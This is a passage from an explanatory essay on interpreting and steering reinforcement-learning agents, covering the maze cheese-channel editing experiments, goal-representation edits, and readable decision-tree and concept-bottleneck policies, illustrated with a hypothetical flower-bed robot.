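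An older experiment did change an agent's route by editing its network. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was later placed elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

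The agent's behaviour already suggested that it was more likely to pursue cheese that looked close, even if a wall made the walk long. In about 5,000 mazes where the agent had to choose, a model using three distances was right 82.4 per cent of the time about whether it would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing that it would. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after the researchers allowed for the walking distance.

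The researchers found that 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through the network were most active at the cheese's position. To test whether the agent used these channels, they replaced the activity in them with activity from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the point of choice changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The second figure is needed as a control because it measures the disruption caused by the replacement itself and by other information in those channels.

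Editing just one of the 32,768 numbers in that layer was often enough to send the agent towards a place with no cheese. This didn't work everywhere, and moving the real cheese had a stronger effect than editing all 11 channels, so the network must have had other ways of tracking the cheese.

These edits show that the channels affected the route and didn't merely record the cheese. But the edits changed where the agent acted as if the cheese was, which is closer to planting a false belief than to changing a motive, so they don't show how much it valued cheese. Mini and colleagues also calculated the difference in activity between a maze with cheese and the same maze without it. Subtracting this difference made the agent less likely to go to the cheese, often just as if it couldn't see any, but adding it did not make the agent more likely to go there.

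*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) comes closer to editing a motive, and it also concerns detours. Its agents, trained to reach a state that the researchers specified, headed for places that their networks represented as similar to the goal, even when a shorter path was available. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers set the representation of one room to the opposite of the goal's, and the agent found routes that avoided the room. The researchers knew what to edit because, according to their theory of this training method, similarity to the goal acts as an internal reward. The flower-bed designers have no such theory for working out which numbers in their robot's network to change.

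### Policies that people can read

Another option is to train a policy that people can read without decoding it. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) presents SYMPOL, a method that trains a decision tree directly by reinforcement learning, so the tree is itself the policy. In the paper's tests, trees that only imitated a finished network performed much worse than the network, so an explanation based on such a tree may not apply to the network.

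The researchers trained an agent in a small grid world where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The agent solved the task every time, but the tree's rules amounted to avoiding lava and keeping an empty cell on the agent's left, which made it follow the wall. None of the rules was about finding the goal. The researchers predicted that the agent would fail if the layout changed, and it did get stuck when they moved the goal and the lava. After they retrained it with both in random positions, the new tree included a rule for walking into the goal, and the agent solved the varied grids.

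Reading the tree rules out goal-seeking more firmly than a failed probe could, because the probe might have missed the signal, whereas a reader can check every rule in a tree this small. Neural networks trained on the same task also got stuck, but that alone doesn't show that they were following walls.

A readable policy also exposed the Pong agents' reliance on the opponent's paddle. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) gave their policy a list of objects and the relations between them, such as the distance from the ball to a paddle. They then converted its small decision network into a tree, which showed that the policy relied on the opponent's position. When they hid the opponent, an ordinary deep-learning agent failed to catch the ball. They could correct their own policy by removing the opponent's position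 from the distances it received.

Readable policies can perform worse than ordinary networks. On a simulated lunar landing, SYMPOL averaged a score of −57, compared with 241 for an ordinary network. Their inputs also have to mean something to people, which is easier to arrange in a grid world than with camera images.

If the flower-bed designers trained a decision tree with separate inputs for flowers, soil, walls and paving, they could see which input triggered the left turn. They would still have to test the old robot separately. If the rule were "if there is soil ahead, turn left", they could not tell from the tree whether the robot dislikes soil or expects to get stuck in it, because the tree goes straight from what the robot sees to what it does, with no separate place for a value or an expectation. On Dennett's view, the designers should use whichever description better predicts what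 the robot does when the size of the prize changes. If its route never changes with the prize, there may be nothing more to find than the rule about soil.
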